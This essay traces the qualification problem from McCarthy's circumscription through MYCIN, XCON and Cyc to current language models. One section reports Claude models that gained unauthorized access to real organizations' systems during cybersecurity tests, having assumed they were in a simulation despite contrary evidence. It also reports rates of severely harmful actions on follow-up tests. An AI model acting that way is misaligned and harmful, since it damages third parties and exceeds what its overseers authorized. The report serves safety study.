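You can start the car exactly when it has fuel and nothing abnormal prevents it. A potato in the tailpipe is such an abnormality, and the car has fuel now. These facts don't require anything to be abnormal, so circumscription makes the abnormality predicate, Ab, false everywhere. The program then infers that the car can be started in the initial situation, Poss(Start, S0), and that there is no potato in the tailpipe, even though nobody has checked.

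Then a neighbor reports a potato in the tailpipe, and somebody adds InPipe(S0). The second axiom now makes Ab(Start, S0) true, even though the program minimizes Ab. The program withdraws Poss(Start, S0) and concludes its negation. All the old axioms stay in place, and an engineer who later thinks of dead batteries can add DeadBattery(s) → Ab(Start, s) without changing the rule about starting.

Someone still has to tell the program which other predicates it may adjust to keep abnormality low. InPipe has to be one of them, or the program could not assume that there is no potato in the pipe. In McCarthy's main example, about which birds can fly, a program allowed to adjust too many predicates concludes that there are no birds, since birds count as abnormal among objects in general. Each new kind of flightless bird also requires two more axioms, and McCarthy even allowed for canaries that are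 not birds, in case somebody used the word in its 1930s gangster-movie sense.

McCarthy had hoped that minimizing the abnormality predicate Ab would be enough to express common sense, but shortly before his deadline he found that it wasn't. In one set of axioms, objects normally can't fly, canaries normally can, and Tweety is a canary. Tweety has to be an exception to one of the two rules, and plain circumscription doesn't determine which. McCarthy thought that ranking the abnormalities by priority would help, but he had no general way to state the ranking. There were also no programs that reasoned by circumscription. When he checked the bird example with an interactive theorem prover, the proof took 21 steps, and he had to choose the substitutions himself and enter the circumscription formula as an assumption.

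### Potatoes and glue

A more damaging objection came from Lifschitz in 1987, as Thielscher, in *The Qualification Problem*, recounts. Minimizing abnormality goes wrong when one action disables another. Suppose the program also has axioms about inserting a potato:

Poss(Insert, s) ↔ ¬Ab(Insert, s)

Poss(Insert, s) → InPipe(Result(Insert, s))

You can insert a potato in the tailpipe unless something abnormal prevents it, and a successful insertion leaves the potato in the pipe. If somebody inserts a potato and then tries to start the car, it won't start. But there are two ways to keep abnormality to a minimum. In the intended one, the insertion works and an abnormality then prevents the car from starting. In the other, the insertion inexplicably fails (perhaps the potato is too heavy), the pipe stays clear, and the car starts. Removing either abnormality forces the other, so the program cannot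 predict whether the car will start. Thielscher calls the unwanted version an anomalous model and compares it to the gun that unloads itself in the Yale shooting problem.

His glue example shows a worse problem. A robot has some glue and two clear blocks, and nothing is wrong, so it should be able to move block A onto block B. But gluing A to the table would make A immovable, and the situation calculus describes the result of gluing whether or not the robot ever does it. The axioms therefore entail an abnormality somewhere. The abnormality should come after the gluing, but in other minimal models A is already stuck, the gripper is already broken, or the glue is unusable. Thielscher points out that no single action is possible in every minimal model. A cautious robot would therefore never act, simply because its knowledge base describes how to use glue.

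What distinguishes the intended model is that its abnormality has a cause. Gluing a block explains why it won't move, whereas nothing explains the broken gripper. Thielscher's repair is to treat an action's being disqualified as a fluent. The program assumes that nothing is disqualified at the start. After that, a disqualification can appear only if something causes it, and it then persists like any other fluent. Thielscher, in *Challenges for Action Theories*, gives a rule for the car that amounts to this:

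InPipe causes Ab(Start)

The program assumes by default that nothing is abnormal at S0, so a potato can be inserted in the pipe. Once the potato is there, the causal rule makes starting the car abnormal, and the program predicts that the car won't start. It can't conclude instead that the insertion was abnormal, because the default rules out abnormalities that have no cause.

Yoav Shoham's earlier method handles the potato in the tail pipe by minimizing abnormalities at earlier times first. Thielscher objects that it doesn't work for actions whose outcomes are uncertain, such as leaving the car in a neighborhood with a known "tail pipe marauder". His own method handles such actions, and he reports using it to control robots.

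### Exceptions outside the vocabulary

Suppose an animal has chewed through the car's ignition cable. If the knowledge base has a predicate for damaged cables and somebody enters the fact, the program will withdraw its conclusion that the car will start. If nobody opens the hood, the program will keep that conclusion. And if the knowledge base has no term for cables, even a mechanic who has found the damage can't describe it to the program. So a program can withdraw a default only for an exception that its vocabulary can express and that someone or something has reported to it.

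The mechanic's one option is to enter Ab(Start, S0) directly. McCarthy wanted this kind of flexibility when he proposed adding "something wrong with the boat" to the ontology as a category. He challenged anyone who disliked such entities to find another way to express the sentence "Besides leakiness, there is something else wrong with the boat". The category lets the program record that a plan won't work, but a program with only this fact can't infer that a new cable would fix the car.

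Thielscher's formalism also allows an action to fail after the program has ruled out every obstacle it can represent. He calls such failures miraculous, and the program accepts one only as a last resort. This is a reasonable way to represent ignorance, but the program still has no category for whatever caused the failure.

Ginsberg and Smith divide the qualification problem into three difficulties. The ontology may be unable to express every qualification, writing them all down may be infeasible, and checking them all may take too long. They address the second and third by having the program test an action's results against general constraints, for example that an engine can't run with a blocked exhaust. That one constraint covers potatoes, rags and snow in the exhaust. Someone still has to specify which constraints can block which actions, since a potato in the space shuttle's exhaust nozzle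 would not prevent a launch. They set aside qualifications that the ontology can't describe. McCarthy's method has the same limitation, because its conclusions are correct only if the program has "taken into account" all the relevant facts.

### Models that took the real internet for a simulation

Learned systems also act on assumptions about what is normal, although nobody writes these down as axioms. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that some of its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three real organizations during cybersecurity tests. It later found a fourth incident. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected.

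At first Anthropic considered these incidents closer to operational failures, because the models' written reasoning regularly described their surroundings as simulated. Anthropic revised this view in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), concluding that the reasoning was biased and the conduct reckless. The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5. Researchers took the outputs the model had received during the test and showed them one at a time to separate copies of it, which judged 79% of them to be evidence of a real system. In the test itself, the model's reasoning clearly drew that conclusion about 1% of the time.

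This resembles the qualification problem because the model's default assumption, that it was in a simulation, made its actions seem harmless, and the model should have dropped that assumption when evidence contradicted it. The assumption may have come from training. Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations, so its models may tend to assume they are in one whenever they are uncertain, though the company found no definitive cause.

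But Mythos 5 already had the category it needed, so a richer vocabulary would not fix its failure. At one point its reasoning included the remark that something "smells like the REAL internet", but one step later it went back to treating the system as a simulation. McCarthy's program withdraws a conclusion as soon as the exception is among its facts, whereas Mythos 5 carried on despite the evidence. When researchers strengthened the signs that the system was real, that possibility came up more often in the model's output, but its actions hardly changed. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was real mostly stopped it.

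Claude Opus 4.7 is a closer match. In its reasoning, it correctly identified the target as a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead significantly less often, so this default assumption did respond to exceptions.

The closest parallel to McCarthy's boat is a gap in Anthropic's testing. Anthropic had never tried its models on a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no intended solution within its scope. It has since added such tests, and thinks other gaps probably remain. The new tests are also simulations, so a model that treats its surroundings as unreal is correct. In one of them, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only when they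 had expressed the belief that the environment was simulated.

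## MYCIN and XCON: expert systems outside their categories

McCarthy's rowboat can fail in endless ways, and he wanted programs that could handle any of them. In the 1970s, other researchers set a less ambitious goal and built expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's knowledge to one narrow kind of problem. Choosing antibiotics requires knowledge of only a small part of the world, so the builders of a program for that task could hope to write down most of what mattered.

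Hand-written categories worked in narrow domains. MYCIN, built at Stanford University, chose antibiotics about as well as the university's specialists. XCON, built for the Digital Equipment Corporation, worked out the parts and layout for nearly all the company's orders for one major line of computers. But both programs relied on people to describe each case in the right terms and to notice when those terms didn't fit.

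### How MYCIN reached a conclusion

A doctor treating a severe infection often can't wait for laboratory results. According to *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, identifying a bacterium with certainty usually took 24 to 48 hours or more, so the doctor had to choose drugs that would cover the likely bacteria. Edward Shortliffe developed MYCIN, named after a common ending for antibiotic names, for his dissertation to help with this choice. He worked with the computer scientist Bruce Buchanan and the physicians Stanley Cohen and Stanton Axline.

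MYCIN stored each fact as an object, an attribute and a value, for example that the site of culture 2 is the throat. Each fact had a certainty factor, a number from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). The medical knowledge was in if-then rules, about 500 by 1978. *The Structure of the MYCIN System* (van Melle, 1978) includes a rule that if an organism is gram-negative (a result of a staining test), rod-shaped and anaerobic, there is suggestive evidence, with a certainty factor of 0.6, that it belongs to the genus *Bacteroides*.

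MYCIN applied its rules by backward chaining, working from a goal back to the data. To identify an organism, it retrieved every rule with a conclusion about identity and checked each rule's conditions. If it lacked a fact that a condition required, finding that fact became a new goal, with its own list of rules. When no rule could supply the fact, the program asked the clinician. If the clinician didn't know either, MYCIN skipped the rule that required the fact.

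The certainty factor in a rule was a specialist's estimate of how much the evidence should strengthen belief in the conclusion. *Major Lessons from This Work*, a retrospective by MYCIN's builders, gives the approximate meaning for a hypothesis h and supporting evidence e:

CF ≈ (P(h|e) − P(h)) / (1 − P(h))

P(h) is the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence, and P(h|e) is its probability afterward. If the evidence raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.68, it closes 0.48 of the 0.8 that separated the hypothesis from certainty, so the factor is 0.6. The builders later conceded that their justification of the numbers by probability theory was flawed. In practice, the specialists had mixed how likely an organism was with how dangerous it would be to leave it untreated. The exact values mattered little, and the specialists needed only four or five levels of strength.

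### One rule in a consultation

*Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation* records a session from 1978 about a real patient, a 34-year-old man treated at Stanford. (MYCIN played no part in his treatment.) The program asked 43 numbered questions. Question 35 was whether his meningitis was a hospital-acquired infection. Instead of answering, the clinician typed WHY, and MYCIN displayed the rule it was trying to apply, RULE545. The rule has six conditions, and most of them depend on a judgment that the clinician had made or was about to make:

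| Condition | How MYCIN established it | What the clinician had to judge |
|---|---|---|
| The infection is meningitis | "Yes" to questions 14 and 15, about a patient with a spinal fluid culture | Whether his headache or other symptoms were abnormal, and whether a physician had documented signs such as a stiff neck |
| The stained smear showed no organisms | The clinician entered none | Whether anything on the slide was an organism |
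| The infection is bacterial | Seven other rules, with a final certainty of 0.98 | Which findings and measurements to enter |
| The patient has not had neurosurgery | "No" to question 32 | Whether any of his past surgery was neurosurgery |
| The patient is more than 10 days old | His age, from question 2 | Nothing |
| He acquired the infection in the hospital | "Yes" to question 35 | Whether it began before or after admission |

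MYCIN took the lowest certainty among the rule's six conditions, 0.98, and multiplied it by the rule's factor for the bacterium *E. coli*, 0.75, to get 0.735, which it reported as 0.74. It combined two positive factors x and y as x + y(1 − x), so each new piece of supporting evidence closed part of the remaining gap to 1. A second rule, which used the patient's white blood cell count, raised the certainty of *E. coli* to 0.93. MYCIN finally recommended ampicillin and gentamicin to cover four possible organisms, with doses calculated from the man's weight.

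Question 35 was probably easy to answer here, because the man had been on an intravenous antibiotic for six days before the meningitis appeared. If a patient falls ill the day after admission, the clinician has to decide what "hospital-acquired" means, and RULE545 does not help with that.

In question 21, MYCIN asked whether the patient was a "compromised host", and gave alcoholism, sickle-cell disease and immunosuppression as examples. The clinician typed "yes", but then answered "no" to questions about immunosuppression and recent alcoholism. The reason for the "yes" may have been the patient's burns, which came up at question 39, or something else, but MYCIN never asked. It treated the "yes" as certain because the clinician hadn't entered a lower certainty.

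The program had 65 attributes of this kind in 1975, and its designers had fixed the range of answers in advance for most of them. Shortliffe (1976), in *Details of the Consultation System*, wrote that a full set of values would completely specify a patient's status if the attributes covered everything clinically relevant. He called that coverage "a dubious assumption at present".

### MYCIN against the specialists

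In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (1979), Yu, Fagan and colleagues tested the program on ten difficult meningitis cases from a county hospital. A physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods picked the cases, which had to include bacterial, viral, fungal and tuberculous infections. Each case had ten prescribers: MYCIN, five Stanford faculty specialists, a research fellow in infectious diseases, a resident, a medical student, and the doctors who had actually treated the patient. The Stanford prescribers worked from the same written summaries used for MYCIN's input.

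Eight specialists from other institutions then judged the 100 prescriptions. They didn't know who had written each one, or that one prescriber was a computer program. A prescription counted as acceptable if a judge considered it equivalent to their own choice or a reasonable alternative.

| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings, out of 80 | Cases accepted by at least five judges, out of 10 | Cases where the drugs missed a treatable organism |
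|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Treating doctors | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty specialists (average of five) | 44.4 (55.5%) | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN had the highest score, though it beat the best faculty member by only two ratings out of 80. It also prescribed fewer drugs than the treating doctors, who had given two or three drugs in eight cases, six of which needed at most one. The judges often disagreed. In one of the three cases where MYCIN failed to win a majority, it prescribed penicillin alone, as did four of the judges. The other four added a second drug and rated penicillin alone unacceptable.

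Although Yu and colleagues acknowledge that ten cases is a small number, the result is impressive. It supports a claim about inference but not about describing patients, because someone had already examined each patient, decided what to record and written a summary. Every patient also had meningitis, so the test did not show whether MYCIN could recognize a case outside its domain.

### Cholera, amniotic fluid and a rusty car

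McCarthy (1984), in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, accepted that MYCIN performed at an expert level, but asked what would happen if a case fell outside its scope. He called expert systems "brittle", meaning that they are hard to extend beyond the scope their designers intended and usually don't detect when a problem is beyond their limits.

His main example is a patient with cholera bacteria in the intestines. If you report this to MYCIN, it recommends two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die long before the course was over, because cholera kills by dehydration and the urgent need is to replace fluids.

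McCarthy traced the problem to MYCIN's ontology, which included bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments, but not doctors, hospitals, illness or death. RULE545 mentions hospitals, but only inside the yes-or-no attribute "hospital-acquired", and the program had no hospitals as objects with properties of their own. McCarthy also denied that patients were really part of the ontology, since MYCIN never compared one patient with another. This was slightly too harsh, because Shortliffe's account lists the patient among the program's ten types of object, although only the patient can't occur more than once in a consultation.

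MYCIN behaved better when the organism itself was missing from its vocabulary. Researchers came to understand the bacterium behind Legionnaires' disease only after the program was finished, and a user who typed in a new bacterium got the reply "unrecognized response". That reply is unhelpful, but the user at least knows to look elsewhere. The cholera case is more dangerous because MYCIN accepts every term in the report. The program had no representation of how the disease harms the patient, so nothing in its rules conflicted with the advice.

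McCarthy found another gap by entering into MYCIN that a male patient's culture came from amniotic fluid, the fluid around a fetus. The program accepted this, even though one of its rules said that male patients are not pregnant. Nobody had written a rule connecting amniotic fluid to pregnancy, a connection no doctor would need to be told. *Major Lessons from This Work* calls the input malicious, but adds that people with no medical training, including one of the book's authors, had produced similar errors by accident.

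Douglas Lenat, who founded Cyc to cure this sort of brittleness, used a more comical example. A program for diagnosing skin diseases is given a description of a rusty old car and diagnoses measles. This could happen because its questions cover whether there are spots and what color they are, and the answers for the car are "yes" and "reddish brown". No question covers whether the patient is alive, or a person, because the programmers expected only people. In terms of the qualification problem, "the patient is a human being" is a condition on every rule in the program that nobody would think to write down.

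McCarthy acknowledged that a physician would know to treat the diarrhea, and that MYCIN did reasonably well if its user had common sense and understood its limits. No doctor would ask it about a car. Doctors never used MYCIN, but mainly for reasons other than brittleness. Its builders had intended to try it on hospital wards but never did, and they stopped developing its medical knowledge in the late 1970s. By their account, a consultation meant typing answers to 50 or 60 questions when a doctor could phone a specialist instead, and the computers that ran the program were too expensive for something that covered only meningitis and blood infections. Still, a program that needs a user with common sense can assist a doctor but can't safely replace one, because only the doctor can recognize an unsuitable case.

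### Choosing from a fixed list

William Clancey, who had worked on MYCIN, argued in "Heuristic Classification" (1985) that many expert systems that looked very different were solving the same kind of problem. Each selected an answer from categories its builders had listed in advance. In his account, the program first abstracts the data, turning particular measurements into general descriptions. It then uses rules of thumb to match these descriptions to a broad class of solutions, and finally refines that class to a specific answer.

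In Clancey's example from MYCIN, a white blood cell count below 2,500 is low, which makes the patient immunosuppressed and therefore a compromised host. Compromised hosts tend to get infections from gram-negative bacteria, and *E. coli* is one of these. The link from compromised hosts to gram-negative bacteria is a heuristic that rests on clinical experience and leaves out the biology that explains it. The steps before and after it mostly follow definitions or move between general and specific categories.

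Even the abstraction step can involve an unstated choice of definition. The man in the 1978 consultation had a white cell count of 1,900, so in Clancey's scheme he was immunosuppressed. But his clinician had answered "no" when asked whether he was immunosuppressed, a question that gave steroids, chemotherapy, radiation, leukemia and lymphoma as examples. Both uses of the word are reasonable, but Clancey's covers anyone with too few white cells, while the question was about treatments or diseases known to weaken immunity.

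MYCIN's list contained 120 organisms, of which only 25 had rules linking them directly to evidence. The list still allowed many diagnoses, since a patient may need treatment for several organisms at once and there are more than a billion ways to choose six from 120. But no diagnosis could include an organism that wasn't on the list. The builders concluded that the method suits problems in a "closed world", where a limited vocabulary covers everything that needs describing. They reused the inference engine, without the medical rules, for advice on lung function, blood clotting and structural engineering.

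They also found that some mistakes did much less harm than others. If a laboratory result was wrong or a rule was missing, other evidence usually led to the right answer because the rules overlapped. A missing concept was harder to fix. More rules about which drugs kill which bacteria, for example, would not have saved the cholera patient. *Major Lessons from This Work* acknowledges that the team was always tempted to add rules and attributes before reconsidering the whole framework, and so would be slow to correct its fundamental limitations.

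### XCON and a changing catalog

XCON, originally called R1, put together a configuration, the full set of parts for a computer and their arrangement, rather than choosing from a list of finished answers. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, say it began in 1978 as a joint project between Digital and a group under John McDermott at Carnegie Mellon University. A customer's order might leave out a cable or include parts that didn't fit together. The program added or substituted whatever was needed and drew diagrams of the 90 or so components in a typical machine. Three earlier attempts to automate this job with ordinary programming had failed.

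The rules worked forward from the order to a complete layout. Roughly, when the program is fitting modules into a box and has chosen the next one to place, one rule makes it check whether there is panel space for a component called a multiplexer.

XCON had a large advantage over MYCIN because it worked from a manufacturer's own catalog, which is probably as close to a closed world as industry gets. Digital designed the computers, so it could decide what the parts were and record their properties in a database. Nobody had to judge whether a part was a power supply the way a clinician had to judge whether a patient was a compromised host.

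But the catalog kept changing. The first prototype, tested in early 1980, had about 750 rules and a database of some 4,000 parts. By 1986, after more than 50 person-years of work, the program had about 3,500 rules. Bobrow and colleagues report that, of the roughly 2,500 additional rules, somewhat less than 40% made major refinements to the program's existing knowledge and 10% made minor ones. About 35% dealt with new types of computer, and the remaining 15% extended the task to jobs such as laying out cables and arranging racks on the floor. So about half of the growth came from new machines and duties, and the other half from knowledge that the first version had lacked or got wrong.

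XCON kept growing. Elliot Soloway, Judith Bachant and Keith Jensen reported in 1987 that it had 6,200 rules, that about half of them changed every year, and that changing them was getting harder. A new rule could interact with old ones, and engineers might then have to redesign a whole set, even though in principle they could add or edit one rule without touching the others.

Digital still considered the effort worthwhile. By 1986 the program was configuring over 97% of orders for VAX-11 computers, faster and more accurately than before. Accuracy was valuable because customers paid only once their machines worked, and a missing part could delay payment. Virginia Barker and Dennis O'Connor of Digital estimated in 1989 that XCON and its related systems brought the company a net return of more than $40 million a year. Few expert systems did as well, and the market for them collapsed around the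 end of the 1980s.

XCON's success doesn't refute McCarthy, because Digital employed people to do what the program couldn't. When users reported a problem, a group at the company sorted it by cause, such as a wrong description of a part, a wrong rule, a missing rule or a mistake in the order, and a particular person was responsible for fixing each type. The program remained useful because this group kept finding cases XCON's categories didn't cover and rewriting the rules to include them.

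### Inconsistent answers from current models

A current language model has no list of 120 organisms. Asked about cholera, it will normally bring up rehydration, because rehydration appears in the texts it learned from. It can also discuss a rusty car without diagnosing it with a disease. In this sense, learned systems have largely escaped the brittleness that McCarthy and Lenat described.

They do make surprising mistakes on easy questions, however. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens with 544 questions that most people can answer, some of them about pictures. One asks how many of the coffee mugs in the front of an image have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in 136 families of four, each with one original question and three variations with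 different wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

The five best of the 18 models tested gave the right answer 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required a model to be right across repeated tries and all the variations in a family, the average for those five fell to 85.8%. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%. Across all 18 models, the gap between a model's best performance and its reliable performance ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

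Some of this drop is arithmetic, since a model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, will get four answers in a row right only about 89% of the time. The researchers also chose the harder of the easy questions, keeping an original question only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four tries. Even so, anyone who wants to automate a task that runs thousands of times a day needs the lower number.

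MYCIN failed in a different way, because it lacked a category it needed. The program was deterministic, so given the same answers it would have recommended tetracycline alone for the cholera patient on every run. The best current models clearly have the categories they need to count mugs, since they usually succeed, but they apply them unreliably. Perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text. MYCIN left perception to the clinician, while these models interpret the picture themselves and introduce errors in doing so.

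Neither kind of failure comes with a warning. A wrong count of mugs can look just like a right one, as the tetracycline recommendation looked like any other. But a MYCIN user could at least type two question marks to see every answer the program would recognize. Nobody can print such a list for a language model, and Kelly and colleagues began their search for weak spots by collecting failures that people had posted on social media.

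## Cyc: forty years of writing common sense by hand

Lenat wanted to prevent mistakes like the measles diagnosis by writing down what everybody knows, such as that cars don't catch diseases, and making it available to every program. His earlier programs for automated discovery had found some interesting mathematics and then stalled, which convinced him that a program can't keep learning without a broad base of knowledge. In 1984 he began the Cyc project at MCC, a research consortium in Austin, Texas. According to Copeland's *CYC*, the project had an initial budget of $50 million and aimed to encode a significant share of the common sense of a 20th-century Westerner.

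The project moved to a new company, Cycorp, in 1995 and continued after Lenat died in 2023. Its staff wrote about 30 million rules and facts, but Cyc never reached the stage at which it was supposed to learn the rest by reading. Cycorp published little and removed most of its public documentation around 2015. Much of what outsiders know comes from Yuxi Liu's *Cyc* (2025), a long essay based on papers, lectures and old news reports.

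### The plan of 1985

Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) argued in *CYC* that expert systems were limited because they were brittle and because adding knowledge to them took too much labor. They expected a large store of general knowledge to relieve both problems. A program that met an unfamiliar case could fall back on more general facts or on an analogy with a distant field. A person adding an entry on tigers could copy the one on lions and change what differed.

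The main example is in effect an attempt to solve the qualification problem. An engineer building a medical program enters the rule that if a doctor asks a patient "Do you have x?" and the patient says yes, the patient has x. In an ordinary expert system, asking is just a function that returns yes, no or unknown. Cyc's interface requires the engineer to classify asking under existing concepts, as a kind of querying, which is a kind of communicating and also involves remembering. These concepts already have conditions for success: the listener has to understand the message, the speaker has to want to send it, and the memory has to be accurate. Cyc negates these conditions to produce six ways the rule can fail. For example, the patient may have misunderstood the question or not wanted to tell the truth.

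This takes less work than listing everything that can go wrong with McCarthy's boat, because someone states a condition on communication once and every rule about asking or telling inherits it. But Lenat and his co-authors acknowledge that a deeper search would find more exceptions, such as a deaf patient whose silence the doctor takes for "I don't know".

Cyc's developers planned to fill the knowledge base by first encoding 400 articles from a one-volume desk encyclopedia, each of a different type. Between 1988 and 1993, a team of 10 to 50 people would add the other 30,000 or so by copying and editing. Most articles were one paragraph long, and at one paragraph per person per day, the work came to about 150 person-years.

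The plan depended on later articles requiring far fewer new common-sense entries. In the fall of 1985, an average article required dozens. The Cyc team guessed that after a few thousand articles the rate would settle at about one new entry for every ten articles. In Lenat's larger plan, as Liu describes it, Cyc would by then have enough knowledge to learn by reading, and after catching up with human knowledge it would run its own experiments.

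### What encyclopedias leave out

A program needs both the facts an encyclopedia states and the knowledge its writer assumed readers already had. Two sentences the Cyc team got from McCarthy became the standard example: "Napoleon died on St. Helena. Wellington was saddened."

A reader assumes that Wellington was alive when Napoleon died and had heard the news. Lenat and colleagues tried to write down why. People react to an event only if they are conscious of it, which requires being alive and either witnessing it or hearing about it. They live for one continuous stretch of time and can't be in two places at once. News about famous people spreads, especially to their allies and enemies, but nobody would expect Wellington to have heard if Napoleon's barber had died on St. Helena that day. To explain why the news spread, the team had to include the curiosity of listeners and the self-importance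 of people with something to tell, and ended up sketching a hierarchy of human goals.

The 1985 method already included a step for such unstated facts. By about 1990, according to Liu, they had become the main target, a change Lenat called going "from the black to the white", meaning from the print to the space around it. The drawback was that nobody could look these facts up.

*Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) describes how Cyc's staff, known as ontologists, found common-sense knowledge to write down. An ontologist would take a sentence such as "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet" and ask how a reader knows whose head it is. The reader knows that horses have heads and barns don't. The ontologist would then generalize this to "animals have heads", and add that a horse has only one head, keeps it for life and doesn't share it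 with another horse. Generalizing takes judgment. The rule that two horses don't share a leg extends to physical objects and their parts, but not to everything an object has, since two objects can have the same owner.

### CycL and the upper ontology

Cyc began with frames, records with labeled slots such as color or ingredients. These were too weak to express what people want, believe or fear. By the late 1980s the team had switched to a logical language, CycL, which includes all of first-order logic and also allows statements about other statements. Three assertions, lightly adapted from Liu, show what it looks like:

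(#$isa #$Socrates #$MaleHuman)

(#$genls #$MaleHuman #$Human)

(#$implies (#$isa ?X #$Human) (#$mortal ?X))

Terms from Cyc's vocabulary begin with #$, and variables begin with a question mark. The term #$isa puts an individual in a collection, and #$genls places one collection inside a more general one. For example, if Socrates is in the collection of male humans, all male humans are humans, and all humans are mortal, then Cyc can infer that Socrates is mortal without anyone having to write it.

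The upper ontology is the top of this hierarchy. It starts with Thing, which contains everything, and continues with broad divisions such as individuals and mathematical things. A good general category can replace many separate rules. Cyc should be able to conclude that no moose is a mouse, but stating this for every pair of the 10,000 most common kinds of living things would take on the order of 100 million rules. Lenat and Marcus report that a single rule replaced these by letting Cyc assume that two groups in the biological classification share no members unless one falls under the other.

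Nearly all of Cyc's rules hold only by default, and defaults can conflict. Suppose Fred is a Spaniard who lives in Vitoria. Most Spaniards speak Spanish at home, but in Lenat and Marcus's example most residents of Vitoria speak Basque. Cyc collects the arguments on each side and applies further rules to choose between them. Here the more specific argument takes precedence, so Cyc concludes that Fred speaks Basque. McCarthy had faced the same kind of conflict over whether Tweety the canary can fly, and had no general way to state which default should take precedence.

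Inference in such an expressive language is slow. Cyc's builders therefore separated what the system knows from how it reasons, much as McCarthy and Hayes had done in 1969. Ontologists write each assertion in CycL, and the system also stores it in other forms for specialized reasoners. One reasoner keeps a precomputed table of which places lie inside which others, so it can look up in one step whether Austin is in the Milky Way. Cyc had 20 such reasoners in 1989 and over 1,100 by 2023.

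Cyc also had a general theorem prover that could in principle work on any assertion. Lenat admitted that more than a million queries in a row had timed out when they reached it, and that his team had quietly turned it off about a decade earlier. So although CycL can express almost anything, Cyc can draw only the conclusions its specialized reasoners can reach.

### Microtheories

A knowledge base this broad soon contains contradictions. For example, there are Jedi in *Star Wars* but none in the real world. Socrates is alive in 450 BC and dead in 1995. Christians hold that Jesus is the son of God, and Muslims deny it. In ordinary logic a contradiction implies every statement, so a program can't simply store both sides.

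Cyc's builders divided the knowledge base into microtheories, which are local contexts with their own assumptions. Two microtheories may contradict each other, but each should be internally consistent. Like collections, microtheories inherit from more general ones. In one of Liu's examples, a microtheory for the Abrahamic religions contains the belief that Abraham was a prophet, and the Christian and Islamic microtheories both inherit it. By 2023 Cyc had about 10,000 named microtheories.

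In a 1991 paper, Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum argued that a very large knowledge base needs only local consistency, and that global consistency is probably impossible. Microtheories also spare ontologists from beginning every assertion about 2023 with "in the year 2023", because the context supplies the date. If a new assertion contradicts an old one, a software tool alerts the ontologist, who can work out when each holds instead of deleting one.

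But somebody has to decide which microtheory each assertion belongs in. Conesa, Storey and Sugumaran, who studied the research version of Cyc in 2010, found that this could easily take a trained ontologist several minutes. Cyc also needs more rules to carry conclusions from one microtheory to another. If P is true in one microtheory and "P implies Q" is true in a second, the program has to determine in which microtheories it should accept Q. Lenat and Marcus count this among the most important things Cyc has to determine about contexts.

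### How gravity drowned

Lenat came to think that the exact choice of top-level categories mattered little. His example was Electronic Dictionary Research, a Japanese project whose ontology first divided things with souls from things without. It counted large trees, but not small ones, as having souls, so the builders had to state facts about all trees twice, such as their need for water and sunlight. In his view, a poor ontology makes the knowledge base longer but doesn't keep its builders from stating what they need to.

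A story in a 1991 article by Wallich, which Liu quotes, suggests that a choice of representation can lead a system to false conclusions. A researcher working on language understanding had represented falling as a kind of carrying, so that "X fell" became "Gravity carried X downward." The system also had a rule that people drown if they fall into a river, can't swim and have no friends to save them, and it concluded that gravity had drowned.

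The story leaves out the intermediate steps, but they could have gone like this. Suppose Tom falls into the river:

Carry(Gravity, Tom, River)

Carry(a, x, y) → In(a, y) ∧ In(x, y)

In(x, River) ∧ ¬CanSwim(x) ∧ ¬∃f Friend(f, x) → Drowns(x)

The top line records Tom's fall. The next is a rule that anything that carries something to a place arrives there too, which is true of porters and trucks. Substituting Gravity for a gives In(Gravity, River). The program has no record that gravity can swim or has friends, so it treats both as false. The drowning rule then yields Drowns(Gravity).

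Both rules are sensible, but classifying gravity as something that carries was a mistake, because every rule about carriers then applied to it. An engineer could add that only living things drown, but the program might still conclude that gravity gets wet. Fixing the mistake properly means finding and rewriting every fact that describes falling as being carried by gravity.

Cyc itself made a similar mistake in its early years, when it inferred that a bronze statue melted into slag was still a statue. Its rules stated that bronze remains bronze whether solid or liquid, but nobody had added that a statue has to keep roughly its original form. The harm a bad category does therefore depends on which rules use it. Classifying large trees as having souls was harmless as long as no rule inferred anything from having a soul.

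### Forecasts and results

Liu collected the figures that Lenat and Cycorp released over the years, along with their predictions:

| Date | Size and effort so far | Forecast at the time | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | One year of work | A whole desk encyclopedia by 1993, for about 150 person-years | The team turned to unstated knowledge |
| 1990 | About 1 million assertions | Enough knowledge to learn by reading by 1995 | Staff were still entering assertions by hand |
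| 1995 | About 1 million assertions, re-entered in CycL at a cost of 100 person-years | Learning by reading and by discovery within ten years | Neither happened by 2005 |
| 2001 | About 1.5 million assertions; $60 million spent by 2002 | 10 million assertions in 2002 and 100 million by 2007 | About 15 million in 2015 |
| 2022 | About 30 million assertions, $200 million and 2,000 person-years | | |

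The final effort was about 13 times the 1985 estimate. The comparison is slightly unfair, since the estimate covered the entry of one encyclopedia and the goal had grown. But the overrun came early, as Yuret (1996) already described a two-person-century effort in *The binding roots of symbolic AI*.

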